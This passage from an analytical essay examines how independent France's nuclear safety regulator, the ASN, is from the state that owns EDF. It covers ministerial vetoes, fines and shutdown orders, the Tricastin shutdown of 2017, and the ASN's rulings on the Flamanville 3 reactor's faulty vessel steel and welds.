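The division of the power to suspend an installation is more troubling, because ministers decide when a serious danger isn't imminent, and they don't have to follow the ASN's opinion. Many defects in ageing equipment are likely to fall into this category, and a government short of electricity would be most tempted to wait in such cases. If ministers refuse to act, the ASN can still order whatever assessments and repairs a threat makes necessary, without waiting for the reactor's ten-yearly review.

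Ministers could also block sanctions. If an operator ignored a formal notice, the ASN could suspend the installation or have the work done at the operator's expense, but outside emergencies it first had to submit its decision to ministers. The decision took effect unless they objected within fifteen days, or a month if they asked for longer. They had to publish their reasons for any objection. This was a sensible limit on the veto, since a minister who wanted to protect EDF would have had to do so openly. Fines came later, under a separate committee of senior judges.

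Delay could also work against the ASN. If it failed to comment on a draft decree or ministerial order on nuclear safety within two months, the law treated its silence as a favourable opinion. The government could shorten that period in urgent cases.

### A piece of the state

In 2011, Lacoste described the ASN to the deputies as "a piece of the State that does not report to the Government", a phrase he admitted lawyers might find crude. The ASN acted in the state's name and used the state's powers, but no minister was its superior. Its annual report still went to the government, among others, and ministers could ask it for technical studies.

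A deputy, Louis Cosyns, then asked whether the ASN had a government commissioner, an official who attends a body's meetings to present the government's view. Areva's supervisory board had one. Lacoste replied, "to be polite", that he did not want one. He added that it would go against a worldwide trend towards more independent nuclear regulators, and that the ASN already knew the government's position well enough. Even without a vote, such an official would have heard which of the ASN's commissioners were wavering over a decision that mattered to EDF, and could have told the ministry.

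Another deputy, Jean Dionis du Séjour, said that his centrist group favoured independent authorities especially where the state was both regulator and shareholder, as it was with EDF. Lacoste answered with a comparison from health policy, where the same ministry provided care, set prices and approved medicines. He argued that giving one body the main responsibility for safety makes it clearer who is doing what and allows any trade-off between safety and other aims to be made in the open. Under this arrangement, ministers may still put electricity supply first, but they can't present that choice as the safety experts' own.

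Lacoste also offered a rough test of practical independence. If the operators ever all praised the regulator, he said, Parliament should think about replacing it, because without tension there is no real control. He was defending his own institution, though, and a regulator can quarrel with a company over small things while giving way on large ones. Complaints that a regulator is too strict are slightly better evidence, because people rarely make them about a captured regulator. Raphaël Schellenberger, who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, said that most witnesses had praised the ASN and that its independence was recognised, but that some had questioned its delays and the extreme rigour of its demands (Assemblée nationale).

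### What international rules require

Article 8 of the main treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, requires each country to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Each country must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article has no special provision for countries where the state owns the operators.

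Lawyers can read this requirement in a weaker or a stronger way. Bringuier takes the weaker reading, that it concerns the independence of the regulator's function more than that of the regulator as a body. A department inside a ministry might then comply, so long as its work stayed separate from the promotion of nuclear power. France seems to have taken this view in 2002, when it reorganised its safety directorate without making it independent, and Bringuier sees the 2006 law as at least a partial change of mind. The weaker reading is hard to apply to a state that owns its operators, because the government both promotes nuclear energy and uses it through its companies, and a department that answers to ministers can't be very separate from those activities.

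The treaty is also weakly enforced. Japan's arrangements passed an international review with many compliments in 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident. Lévêque notes that only an experienced reader could have found the criticisms in the review.

According to the ASN, a European directive of 2009 confirmed the treaty's provisions and another of 2014 strengthened them. The 2014 directive forbids regulators to take instructions on regulatory decisions from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, and it calls for regulators to have a dedicated and appropriate budget. French law has a broader ban, which covers instructions from anyone. Its funding rules are weaker by the directive's standard, because they guarantee no particular level of funding.

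The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises recommend a clear separation between the state's role as owner and its other roles, particularly market regulation. The guidelines are mainly about fair competition, but the same reasoning applies to safety. France meets the recommendation in form, since it has a shareholding agency, an energy directorate and a safety regulator. Only the regulator is outside the government's chain of command, which is why its legal protection matters.

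### How much independence is enough?

In *L'indépendance de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, des progrès à envisager*, Delzangles (2013) treats a regulator's independence from operators and from the government as a matter of degree, in both its organisation and its work. Delzangles argues that because the French state owns a large part of the main operators, the ASN must be as independent as possible to avoid a conflict of interest that could harm safety. The argument is stronger now that the state has bought the rest of EDF.

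By this standard, the ASN did well on terms of office and freedom from instructions, and less well elsewhere. If a regulator had the greatest possible independence, the person who appoints EDF's head would not also choose most of its commissioners. Only the commissioners themselves or a court could remove a commissioner. The regulator's budget would be fixed for several years, and its technical regulations would take effect without a minister's signature. None of these changes seems impossible, and changing who appoints and removes commissioners would cost almost nothing.

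The commissioners are unelected and their decisions can cost billions of euros, which is an argument for ministerial control. But the courts and parliament can also hold them to account. Under the 2006 law, an operator had two months to challenge the ASN's main decisions in the administrative courts, and people whose health or surroundings were at risk generally had four years. Parliament could question the chair at any time. The case for ministerial control is therefore strongest for general rules and new reactors, where the choice is largely political, and weakest for suspending a particular reactor that the state owns.

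Japan's experience also suggests that Delzangles's argument should not depend on ownership alone. TEPCO was privately owned at the time of the Fukushima accident, yet its regulator was too close to a government that wanted nuclear power to succeed. Shares and dividends give a government another reason to interfere, but a strong enough interest in a company's success can have much the same effect.

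No statute can fully protect a regulator's independence, however, because Parliament can amend it by an ordinary vote, as it did for the 2024 merger. The new authority kept the five commissioners, and ASNR's *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2025) lists guaranteeing the authority's independence as their first duty.

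## Fines and orders to shut reactors down

A regulator can be independent yet lack any penalty that matters to a state firm. France's nuclear regulator, the ASN, can order a reactor to shut down, which costs EDF far more than any fine the law allows. It has done so against EDF's wishes, but it has also let reactors with a known defect run for years, partly because France needed their electricity.

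### From a letter to a stop order

Enforcement usually began with a letter the ASN sent the operator after an inspection, saying what needed correcting. By 2011 it was publishing about 2,000 of these letters a year, as Lacoste told the Assemblée nationale. For a clear breach of the rules, it could send a formal notice with a deadline. If the operator missed the deadline, the ASN could take stronger measures, which it set out in its annual report for 2024. It could make the operator deposit the full cost of the work with a public accountant, or arrange the work itself and bill the operator. It could also charge a penalty for each day of further delay, seek a fine, or suspend the installation. If a risk was both serious and imminent, it could skip the earlier steps and stop the installation at once.

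| Measure | What the operator stands to lose | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection letter | Nothing directly, though the public can read it | About 2,000 a year around 2011 |
| Formal notice | Nothing until the deadline passes | Three in 2024, two of them for nuclear installations |
| Daily penalty | A sum for each day of delay, in proportion to the breach | Little or none by 2018 |
| Administrative fine | Up to €10 million for a nuclear installation | Impossible before October 2021 |
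| Stop order | All sales until the regulator allows a restart | Four reactors at Tricastin in 2017 |

An ordinance of February 2016 created a committee of four senior judges to impose fines, but the judges did not meet until 19 October 2021. They can fine the operator of a nuclear installation up to €10 million. The limit is €1 million for breaches of the rules on nuclear pressure equipment and €30,000 for breaches of those on transporting radioactive material. According to the ASN, its commissioners could open a case only after an operator had failed to comply with a formal notice. An operator that breaks a rule but then obeys the notice therefore pays no administrative fine. In its account of 2024, the ASN mentioned only one meeting of the committee, a yearly exchange of information.

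Inspectors can also report offences to the public prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges. A court can fine a company up to €10 million. It can fine an individual up to €150,000 and imprison them for up to three years. Prison is the only one of these penalties that EDF's owner can't absorb, so it may worry a manager more than a fine on the company would. But inspectors seldom make such reports. They sent prosecutors 14 in 2018 and four in 2024, excluding those on labour matters at power plants.

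In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry into nuclear safety, Pompili (2018) found that the ASN had recently gained stronger powers but made little use of them. Pierre-Franck Chevet, then the ASN's chairman, told the inquiry that the regulator could now increase pressure gradually, and that in a serious case it had always been able to stop an installation without asking anyone. Roland Desbordes, the head of CRIIRAD, an association that monitors radioactivity, described a long series of letters and notices during which the operator stalled. Pompili concluded that the ASN had enough powers and should start using the financial ones.

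Pompili's example was a waste silo at La Hague, which held more than 1,200 tonnes of radioactive waste and caught fire in January 1981. In 2010 the ASN set a binding timetable for removing the waste, and in April 2013 it sent a formal notice to Areva, which then ran the site. In July 2016 inspectors found that Areva had still not begun. The head of Orano, Areva's successor there, told the inquiry in 2018 that the work would start by the end of that year. Pompili thought a daily penalty would have been an effective way to speed up the work. It might have been, though Orano could have passed the cost on to the state, and old waste is hard to handle however much is spent. The ASN clearly could not use its strongest threat, a shutdown, because the silo earned no income for its owner to lose.

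### Ten million euros, or about five days

Suppose that a large French reactor of 1,300 megawatts (MW) stands idle for a day when electricity sells for €60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), close to the average French price at the end of 2016. EDF loses sales of

1,300 MW × 24 hours × €60 per MWh = €1,872,000

or about €1.9 million. The largest administrative fine is therefore worth a little over five days of one reactor's output. Ten weeks of idleness would cost €131 million in sales, thirteen times the fine. EDF would save some fuel, but it would still have to pay its staff and its lenders, so most of the lost sales would be lost profit.

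A fine on EDF stays within the state, which gains as a treasury what it loses as an owner. When a reactor stops, however, France loses the electricity and has to burn more gas and coal or import more power. The loss appears first in EDF's accounts, then reaches the state through smaller dividends and a less valuable company. When EDF needed new capital, most of it came from the state, which promised in early 2017 to put in €3 billion of a €4 billion increase, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF sees record UK output as French drops*. EDF had announced that increase the previous April, before the worst of the outages described below, so they can't have been the original reason for it.

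Customers also bear part of the cost of an outage, because electricity prices rise when supply is short. This reduces EDF's loss, since it can sell the output of its other reactors at the higher price. A company that owns every reactor in the country might in theory lose very little when one stops. The calculation above is therefore an upper estimate of what a short stop costs EDF, and probably an underestimate of what it costs France.

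### The steam generator checks of 2016–2017

In 2015, after excess carbon was found in the steel of Flamanville 3's reactor vessel, the ASN asked EDF to look for the same fault in reactors already running. EDF found it in some steam generators, the heat exchangers that draw heat from the reactor's cooling water. The affected part, the channel head, is a curved piece of steel at the base that helps hold this water in. Too much carbon could make the steel weaker than its designers had assumed, and the reactors' safety depended on these parts never breaking.

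Eighteen reactors had suspect channel heads. In twelve of them, the parts came from a Japanese foundry and were liable to contain especially high levels of carbon. By October 2016 EDF had inspected or was inspecting seven of the twelve during scheduled outages. On 18 October the ASN ordered it to inspect the other five within three months, without waiting for their next refuelling (ASN, *Additional inspections required on steam generators of five EDF reactors*). EDF had already confirmed that it would do this. The reactors had to be shut down for the inspections, but EDF could choose the dates. It announced the following plan (EDF 2016).

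| Reactor | Planned outage | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Tricastin 4 | 22 October to 19 December 2016 | 58 |
| Fessenheim 1 | 10 December 2016 to 3 January 2017 | 24 |
| Gravelines 4 | 17 December 2016 to 10 January 2017 | 24 |
| Civaux 1 | 23 December 2016 to 15 January 2017 | 23 |
| Tricastin 2 | 23 December 2016 to 15 January 2017 | 23 |

The ASN and EDF shared the decision to stop these reactors, but the ASN alone controlled the restarts, and that control turned out to cost EDF more. In November 2016 EDF had to postpone the return of five reactors to the end of December while it was still discussing its safety case with the regulator. In December the ASN accepted EDF's general argument for the ten smaller of the twelve reactors. Even then, according to the ASN's *Situation of the steam generators* (2016), EDF needed separate approval for each restart and had to confirm its assumptions later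 with tests on full-size replicas.

The ASN made some concessions in January 2017, when forecasters expected severe cold. On 11 January EDF asked for two more weeks to inspect Tricastin 2, because of the risk to the grid. The energy ministry's director of energy wrote to the ASN the next day about the danger to supply between 17 and 20 January, according to the recitals of the ASN's decision (ASN, 2017). The ASN judged the delay acceptable for safety and moved the deadline to 3 February that same day. EDF also wanted to postpone the check on Civaux 1 until the end of March, and the ministry had written on 9 January about the risk to supply in the north-west. The ASN cleared Civaux 1, the last of the twelve reactors, to restart on 24 February, after its inspection.

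The ministry was part of the government that owned most of EDF, and its letters supported requests that EDF had made. The letters were not instructions, which the law would have forbidden. The ASN did at least cite them openly in its decisions, so anyone could see that concerns about supply had played a part. The delay was only two weeks, and the ASN may well have been right that it made little difference to safety.

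The checks cut output substantially. EDF began 2016 expecting to produce 408–412 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of MWh) from its French reactors, but by November it had lowered its target to 378–385. It produced 384 TWh, 32.8 TWh less than in 2015, according to Enerdata's *EDF's nuclear generation dipped*. EDF's *Revised 2016 targets reached* (2017) attributes the fall mainly to the additional checks, which led to new outages and lengthened planned ones. Even at €30 per MWh, slightly less than traders were paying in early September for delivery in 2017, the missing electricity would have sold for nearly €1 billion, almost a hundred times the largest fine.

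Prices also rose sharply. The contract for delivery in 2017 went from €32 to €40 per MWh between early September and early October. The average price for immediate delivery in the last quarter of 2016 was €59, 45% higher than a year before, according to the *Observatoire des marchés de gros de l'électricité, du gaz naturel* (2017) from CRE, France's energy market regulator. On three evenings in November the hourly price went above €800. A 7% rise in consumption and a cold November contributed to the increase, but the share of nuclear capacity available was also about ten percentage points below normal, and France imported 70% more electricity than in the same quarter of 2015.

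EDF could not fully profit from these prices because a government scheme let rival suppliers buy some of its nuclear output at a fixed price, which became attractive once the market price rose. In October 2016 EDF asked two ministers to act against "speculative effects", if necessary by temporarily suspending the scheme. Rivals bought nothing through the scheme in the last quarter of 2016, but 20 or 21 TWh in every quarter of 2017, according to CRE's *Observatoire des marchés de gros du 4ème trimestre 2017*. The ministers evidently did not suspend the scheme, although the state, as EDF's owner, would have benefited.

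### Tricastin, 2017

The ASN overruled EDF more plainly at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley. The plant has four reactors of about 915 MW each and sits behind an embankment, roughly six metres below the water level of the adjacent canal. After the Fukushima accident, the ASN asked EDF to study how well the embankment would withstand an earthquake. EDF surveyed it between 2013 and 2016 and found a weak stretch about 400 metres long. On 18 August 2017, EDF reported that this stretch might fail in the strongest earthquake the plant's safety case had to cover.

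The dispute was about which earthquake the embankment had to survive. Engineers start with the most severe earthquake in the region's recorded history, place it close to the site, and assume it happens about once in a thousand years. At Tricastin, this earthquake has a magnitude of 4.7. They then add a margin for uncertainty, which raises the magnitude to 5.2 and the energy about fivefold. EDF had shown that the embankment would survive the smaller earthquake, but it couldn't show this for the larger one. It offered to strengthen the weak stretch within a month and add protection to the wall around the plant within days, and it wanted to keep the reactors running in the meantime.

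The ASN's commissioners heard EDF's case on 26 September and ordered it to shut down all four reactors the next day. A flood could cut off the plant's power and cooling and melt the fuel in all four reactors within hours, according to the ASN's *Earthquake resistance of the Donzère-Mondragon canal embankment*. The flood would also make the site hard for emergency crews to reach. In *Temporary shutdown of the four generation units* (2017), EDF called the shutdown "unjustified" but promised to carry it out without undue delay.

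Under the law, ministers normally decide whether to suspend an installation when a risk is serious but not imminent. The ASN judged the risk from an earthquake stronger than the thousand-year one to be serious and gave the order itself, though few people would call such an earthquake imminent. Its power was therefore less limited in practice than the wording of the law suggests.

The ASN also required safety improvements from Areva, which had several plants on the same site. It let one plant keep running because the plant was turning uranium hexafluoride into a safer chemical form, and stopping it would have left more of the dangerous material in place. Areva had until 31 October to make sure that the plant's systems for containing a leak of toxic gas would work in a flood. Another plant had already stopped for other reasons, and the ASN kept it closed until 23 October, when Areva had made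 similar improvements.

EDF finished strengthening the embankment on 27 October. The ASN and its technical experts at the IRSN then checked the work, and on 5 December the ASN (2017) announced that reactors 2, 3 and 4 could restart. Reactor 1 stayed shut for maintenance. In the nearly ten weeks between the order and the announcement, the four reactors could have produced almost 6 TWh at full power, worth about €330 million at that quarter's average price of €56.6 per MWh. EDF cut its output target for the year in two steps, from 390–400 TWh to 383–387 TWh. It also lowered its forecast of annual earnings by €300 million, partly because its dams were short of water.

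Traders reacted within minutes of the announcement, and the price of electricity for October rose that day from €43.50 to €49 per MWh before easing slightly, according to ICIS's *Forced nuclear shutdown triggers EDF target revision, major increase in winter risk* (2017). EDF expected the reactors back long before early 2018, but prices for that period still rose by almost €3, apparently because traders were worried about further closures. The lasting effect is harder to see, because the average price for the quarter was 5% lower than a year earlier and nuclear availability was almost the same.

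The order may not have made EDF repair the embankment any faster. EDF had offered to do the work within a month, and that is about how long it took. The slow part was the surveying, which went on for years before August 2017, while the reactors were running and the ASN had not yet threatened to stop them. The order did remove most of the danger during the repairs, and it made EDF prove that the repairs had worked before it could sell any more electricity from the plant. The ASN was less strict about the still larger earthquake it had begun to consider after Fukushima. It later told EDF to reinforce the embankment further by the end of 2022, but let the plant run in the meantime, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF ordered to extend work on canal at Tricastin*.

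### When many reactors share a fault

The weak embankment threatened only one plant, but a generic defect can affect much of the fleet at once. Lacoste told the deputies in 2011 that a serious generic defect could put the country's electricity supply at risk.

His main example was the clogging filters, which EDF spent years fixing while its reactors kept running. Reactors don't use these filters in normal operation, so they run well even when the filters are defective. But if the cooling circuit had broken badly in those years and the filters had clogged, the core could have been left without cooling.

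The embankment and the filters would both matter only after a rare event, but the failure of either could then lead to a melted core. The ASN stopped the reactors at Tricastin, whereas the regulator let those with faulty filters run. It may have thought a large leak less likely than a strong earthquake, but Lacoste gave the deputies no probabilities. He stressed practical differences instead. The work on the filters would take years, and closing every affected reactor for that long could have left France short of power.

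A faulty reactor is just as dangerous to people nearby when other reactors share the fault, and an accident somewhere becomes more likely. Yet the more reactors are affected, the harder it is for the regulator to shut any of them down. An operator with a standardised fleet is therefore partly protected from shutdown orders when its problem is largest. This would also be true of a private operator, but a government that owns the fleet has an additional reason to prefer repairs with the reactors running.

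A regulator can let a firm make repairs gradually without giving in to it. In the early 1990s the regulator found a problem with the lids of EDF's reactor vessels and eventually made EDF replace them one after another, at great expense. In Lacoste's account, the Americans preferred to treat this as a purely French problem until a hole almost opened in the lid of one of their own reactors in the early 2000s. The checks on the steam generators were also staggered. But a gradual repair is safe only if the fault doesn't cause an accident first, and the regulator has to take that risk on behalf of people who live near the plants.

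These decisions depend on cost as well as supply. Pompili noted that many of the ASN's requirements repeat the licensing decree's condition about acceptable cost. Chevet defended this on safety grounds, arguing that money spent on an expensive measure with little benefit is not available for better ones. He added that the ASN had never held back a demand it considered absolutely necessary. Yannick Rousselet, an anti-nuclear campaigner, told the inquiry that a safety problem either exists or doesn't, and that if it exists the operator must fix it. Chevet's position is more realistic, since no reactor is perfectly safe. But a regulator may become less willing to judge a measure absolutely necessary if it is very expensive, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

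Hospitals offer a contrast. The ASN has sometimes stopped radiotherapy centres from taking new patients, who then had to travel by ambulance to other centres. Lacoste called these decisions difficult and painful, but they were possible because other centres could treat the patients.

### Stress corrosion and the shortage of 2022

France had far fewer options in 2022, when EDF was dealing with stress corrosion in pipes connected to the main cooling circuits of some reactors. Stress corrosion cracks metal that is under strain in a corrosive environment. The number and length of reactor outages in the winter of 2022–2023 were unprecedented, according to the ASN (2023), and they came during a European energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

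EDF seems to have taken the lead in this case. It cut out sections of pipe to examine them, identified the welds most likely to crack, and decided which reactors to inspect and repair first. The ASN judged these steps appropriate, and its summary of the year mentions no stop order like the one at Tricastin. EDF may have acted because its own engineers were worried. It may also have expected an order if it didn't act, with good reason after Tricastin. If so, counting stop orders would understate the regulator's influence. In either case, a state-owned company kept reactors off when its owner badly needed them, which the theory of lenient regulation would not predict.

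The ASN did relax a different kind of rule that year. Many French reactors take cooling water from rivers and return it warmer, within limits that protect river life. During the heatwave and drought of summer 2022, the ASN accepted some environmental harm because electricity was short, and waived these limits so that five reactors could keep running. These were its first such waivers since 2003. It said that they had no effect on nuclear safety, which is plausible because the limits serve a different purpose. It also called for more research on how repeated discharges of warm water affect rivers.

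In 2013 the ASN warned that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity to cope with a fault in several reactors at once, and it did so again in its report on 2022. This capacity could be other power stations, stronger connections with neighbouring countries, or customers who are paid to use less at short notice. All of these cost money in ordinary years, when they look wasteful. But they would also make it easier for the regulator to order a shutdown, because it would no longer have to choose between a risky reactor and a power cut.

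A government can therefore weaken its nuclear regulator by leaving the country with too little spare generating capacity, without changing the law or cutting the regulator's budget. As EDF's owner, it has a modest financial reason to do so, because plentiful supply lowers the price of the electricity EDF sells. The ASN could recommend more spare capacity, but the energy minister's investment programme largely determined whether anyone would build it.

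## The Flamanville reactor: judging a project the state could not afford to lose

The reactors that the ASN stopped in 2016 and 2017 had been producing electricity for years, and EDF could expect most of them back within weeks. Flamanville 3 had not yet started, and a refusal might have ended the project. It is France's first EPR, a large reactor design that French firms were also building abroad. EDF began construction in December 2007 and planned to start the reactor in 2012. The ASN later ruled on two serious manufacturing faults in it. It accepted a reactor vessel that did not meet the rules but refused to let EDF start the reactor before repairing some badly made welds.

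### Too much carbon in the steel

Areva's Creusot Forge plant made the domes for the bottom and the removable head of the reactor vessel by flattening steel ingots and pressing them into shape. The dome of the head is 4.72 metres across and 23 centimetres thick, according to ASN's *Précisions techniques sur les anomalies de fabrication de la cuve de l’EPR* (2015). Part of an ingot naturally contains too much carbon, and the forge has to remove that part. Creusot Forge didn't remove enough of it, so carbon-rich steel ended up in the middle of both domes, according to ASN's *Anomalie de la cuve du réacteur EPR de Flamanville* (2017). The carbon content there reached 0.32%, when engineers had expected at most 0.22%, according to IRSN's *Note relative à l’examen de l’aptitude au service* (2017).

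Extra carbon makes steel less tough, meaning less able to stop a crack from spreading. In the standard theory of fracture, a crack of depth *a* in steel under stress σ has a stress intensity at its tip of

K = Yσ√(πa)

where Y depends on the shape of the crack and of the part. The crack suddenly spreads if K exceeds the steel's toughness. A 10% loss of toughness therefore makes the deepest harmless crack 19% shallower. Steel also turns brittle when it is cold enough. The extra carbon raised the temperature at which this happens by between ten and a few tens of degrees, according to ASN's *Avis relatif aux conséquences de l’anomalie de concentration en carbone des calottes* (2017), the opinion of its expert committee on pressure equipment. This matters most in an accident that sends cold water into a hot vessel.

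The plant has no equipment to cope with a burst vessel. Its safety case instead relies on "break preclusion": designing, making and inspecting a part so carefully that engineers can treat its failure as ruled out. *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid* (Laponche and Labrousse, 2026) concludes that the steel and its manufacture have to be impeccable. In the 2018 parliamentary inquiry, Pompili called the principle a reasoned bet and wanted the industry to use it less.

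### Installed first, tested later

EDF installed the vessel in January 2014, according to China Daily's *Delay in Flamanville 3 attaining full power* (2025). Areva had not yet finished testing whether its forging process produced sound steel throughout the domes. It ran the tests on a spare dome and gave the ASN the results at the end of 2014. The matching parts were already in the vessel by then, according to Greenpeace's *Irrégularités et anomalies relatives aux composants forgés de Creusot Forge* (2016). The fault became public on 7 April 2015.

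This is the problem of the accomplished fact, in which a firm finishes the work before the regulator can judge it, and undoing it costs far more than waiting would have. The regulator could have anticipated trouble, since Laponche and Labrousse say it warned EDF about serious quality problems at Creusot Forge as early as 2005. Yet it evidently did not make EDF wait for the test results before installing the vessel.

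French law forbids installing or using pressure equipment that doesn't meet its essential safety requirements. One of these is technical qualification, in which the manufacturer shows that it has controlled the risk of uneven steel. The vessel failed this requirement, so Areva had to either replace the faulty parts or obtain an exemption.

Article 9 of an order of 30 December 2015 lets the ASN authorise nuclear pressure equipment that breaks some of the rules if there is a "particular difficulty" and the manufacturer shows that the risks are sufficiently prevented or limited. The manufacturer must also analyse the possible consequences with the operator. The ASN must consult a specialist commission and can attach its own conditions.

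The order came less than nine months after the fault became public, and sixteen days after the ASN accepted, with reservations, Areva's plan for proving that the vessel was strong enough. The timing looks convenient, but it alone doesn't prove that ministers wrote the rule to save one reactor. The environment code allows exemptions for many kinds of hazardous equipment, and the order covers nuclear pressure equipment in general.

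### How Areva tested the vessel

Areva had to show that no crack likely to exist in the domes could spread under any load they might face. This required evidence about the cracks, the steel and the loads.

Areva inspected the reactor's domes again and found no flaw large enough to detect. It then cut up other domes made in the same way and measured how tough the carbon-rich steel was. Finally, it calculated the stresses that temperature and pressure changes would cause in normal operation and in accidents, and compared them with the measured toughness, assuming the worst flaw that might be present.

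The ASN made sure that laboratories outside the Areva group did most of the tests, appointed independent bodies to watch them, and inspected two of Areva's own laboratories. Areva also had to repeat some of the forge's original tests because investigators had found irregularities in the forge's records. The IRSN calculated the steel's strength itself, and its results agreed with Areva's conclusion.

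The expert committee found that the steel was tough enough and that Areva had made cautious assumptions, but that the fault had reduced the margin against sudden fracture. The ASN said the same in its July 2017 presentation, *Anomalie des calottes de la cuve du réacteur EPR de Flamanville*, and concluded that EDF would need to make extra inspections throughout the reactor's life.

### Areva's rescue

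By then the state needed an answer for financial reasons, because the European Commission had made Areva's rescue conditional on the ASN's verdict on the vessel. EDF had agreed to a price of €2.5 billion for all of Areva's reactor business, but it too required favourable conclusions from the ASN about Flamanville 3.

The last steps followed quickly. Engineers from ASN and IRSN signed their joint report, *Analyse des conséquences de l’anomalie des calottes de la cuve* (2017), on 15 June. The expert committee met on 26 and 27 June, and ASN issued a favourable draft opinion on 28 June. EDF then cited the draft when it dropped its requirement about the carbon in the vessel (EDF, 2017). In July the state put its money into Areva.

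The ASN opened a public consultation on 10 July, closed it on 12 September and adopted its final opinion on 10 October. The state therefore paid for the rescue while the consultation was still open. The ASN could still legally change its mind, but a refusal in October would have come too late to stop the payment.

This sequence doesn't show that anyone put pressure on the commissioners. The ASN had accepted Areva's method in December 2015, more than a year before the European Commission tied the aid to the result. EDF could also have released the money without the ASN by dropping its requirement earlier, though its private shareholders would have had good reason to complain. Still, the commissioners knew what depended on their answer, and both the government and EDF acted as if the draft had settled the matter.

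### Strong enough, or good enough?

In its final opinion, the ASN (2017) criticised Areva for misjudging a well-known risk when techniques for eliminating it were available, but concluded that EDF could use the vessel under certain conditions. EDF has to inspect the bottom regularly for cracks in the outermost 20 millimetres of steel on each side. Nobody could confirm that similar inspections of the head were feasible, so the ASN allowed its use only until 31 December 2024. This limit was stricter than the expert committee's advice to give EDF two years to show that it could inspect the head.

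The opinion did not authorise anything. Framatome, which had taken over Areva's reactor business, applied for an exemption in July 2018 and received it on 9 October. To grant it, the ASN had to identify a "particular difficulty", and it accepted Framatome's argument that repairing or replacing the faulty parts, especially the bottom, was "not reasonably envisageable" (*Décision n° 2018-DC-0643 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 9 octobre 2018*, 2018). EDF and Framatome told the ASN that they had no comments on its draft, so they were presumably content with it. The association Global Chance (2018) called the decision unacceptable and asked the ASN to cancel it.

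Two members of the expert committee, Marignac and Autret, had already dissented in June 2017. They did not dispute that the vessel was strong enough, but they disputed that strength alone was sufficient. Nuclear safety relies on "defence in depth", a series of safeguards, each of which is supposed to be sound however sound the others are. The first is good design and manufacture, and the next is monitoring that catches problems early. The rest of the committee agreed that the fault had weakened the first safeguard, but thought that extra inspections of the vessel's bottom would significantly strengthen the monitoring. Marignac and Autret replied that inspections can only detect cracks and don't restore the lost margin.

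They also argued that the breach was worse because Areva and EDF had finished installing the vessel before examining the steel, and that an exemption would set a lasting precedent. Areva's own documents seemed to show that replacing both the head and the bottom was still technically possible. The ASN had not asked the committee about this.

The majority has the better case on whether the vessel will hold, since the tests were extensive and even the dissenters accepted their method. The dissenters are more convincing on procedure. The ASN spent more than two years establishing whether the vessel was strong enough before it ruled on whether Areva could reasonably replace it. It would have had more freedom to decide if it had obtained an independent assessment of replacement in 2015, before EDF did further work around the vessel.

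### The courts

Several anti-nuclear associations, including Greenpeace France, asked the Conseil d'État to annul the opinion and the authorisation. It rejected both requests on 24 July 2019.

The court refused to consider the challenge to the 2017 opinion because the opinion had no legal effect that could harm the associations. But the draft opinion had already satisfied a condition for €4.5 billion of state aid. Opponents could bring a valid challenge only after the formal authorisation, which came long after the rescue was complete.

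The associations also argued that the order of December 2015 could not apply to older parts, and that an exemption was incompatible with break preclusion. The court held that the ASN could use Article 9 for essential components, even if a company had made them before the order existed. The manufacturer's fault did not rule out an exemption. The court also accepted that the impracticality of repair was a "particular difficulty". A manufacturer can therefore create the difficulty that justifies its own exemption, and its case gets stronger as installation proceeds.

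However, the court read Article 9 as requiring the ASN to set conditions that ensure an "identical" level of safety, and found that it had done so for the vessel. This is hard to reconcile with the ASN's statement that the fault had reduced the safety margins. The two are consistent only if inspections and a new head make up for the lost margin, which Marignac and Autret denied. The associations lost this point partly because they offered no specific evidence that the vessel was less safe. Few outsiders could have produced any, since the tests had required spare domes and specialised laboratories.

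### The welds

The second fault was in the pipes that carry steam from the reactor building to the turbine. The four steam lines pass through the building's double wall, and eight of their welds lie in the narrow space between the walls. EDF had chosen to apply break preclusion to these pipes so that it would not have to design the plant to cope with a break. The government's 2007 decree permitting the reactor then made this approach binding.

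The welds did not reach the promised quality. A subcontractor made them in a workshop and EDF installed the first finished section in June 2014. In July 2015 Framatome found that test samples fell short of the break preclusion standard and told EDF. Installation continued until February 2016. According to ASN's chronology, *Écarts affectant les soudures de traversée VVP en exclusion de rupture*, EDF first told the regulator at the end of January 2017, and only orally. EDF had by then known for eighteen months. The consultancy WISE-Paris (2019) wrote that late detection had once again created an unacceptable fait accompli.

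This time the ASN asked about repair early. In February 2018 it told EDF to examine repairing the welds, and in October it said that it preferred repair and that EDF should start ordering materials. In December EDF instead proposed to leave the welds as they were and prove by tests that a break was still highly improbable, much as Areva had done with the vessel.

The expert committee met in April 2019 and rejected this approach. In ASN's *Avis relatif à la démarche d'EDF de traitement des écarts* (2019), the committee described an especially large number of faults, from unsuitable welding material to poor supervision, and said that EDF must either repair the welds or give up break preclusion. Marignac and Autret were on the committee again, but this time nobody recorded a dissent. According to ASN's *Deviations on the Flamanville EPR steam lines* (2019), tests had also shown that ageing would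 embrittle the metal more than the designers had assumed.

On 7 June 2019 EDF proposed to start the reactor in 2020 and postpone the weld repairs until 2024. It admitted that it could instead repair the welds by the end of 2022, before starting the reactor. The ASN refused the proposal on 19 June in a letter to EDF's chairman (ASN, *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor*, 2019). EDF had not explained why the welds would be safer before the repair than after it. It would also need a new safety case covering a broken steam pipe, which the plant was not designed to survive. The ASN doubted that EDF could produce this safety case faster than it could repair the welds.

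The letter also set out a legal obstacle. A reactor with these welds would not comply with the 2007 decree, so the ASN could not authorise its start-up unless the government changed the decree. The government could have tried to do so, but it would have had to weaken a safety provision openly, for the benefit of EDF, which it mostly owned, and after the regulator had explained the danger.

The ASN presented its answer as an opinion that EDF had requested. It didn't need to issue an order, because EDF couldn't load fuel without its permission. EDF also couldn't blame unreasonable standards, because it had proposed the requirements itself and builders of EPRs in other countries had met equivalent ones.

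### The price of a refusal

EDF had raised its construction cost target from €10.5 billion to €10.9 billion before the refusal, according to World Nuclear News' *Weld repairs to delay Flamanville EPR start-up*. Reuters, in a report carried by Mediapart, said EDF now faced further cost overruns and delays of up to three years.

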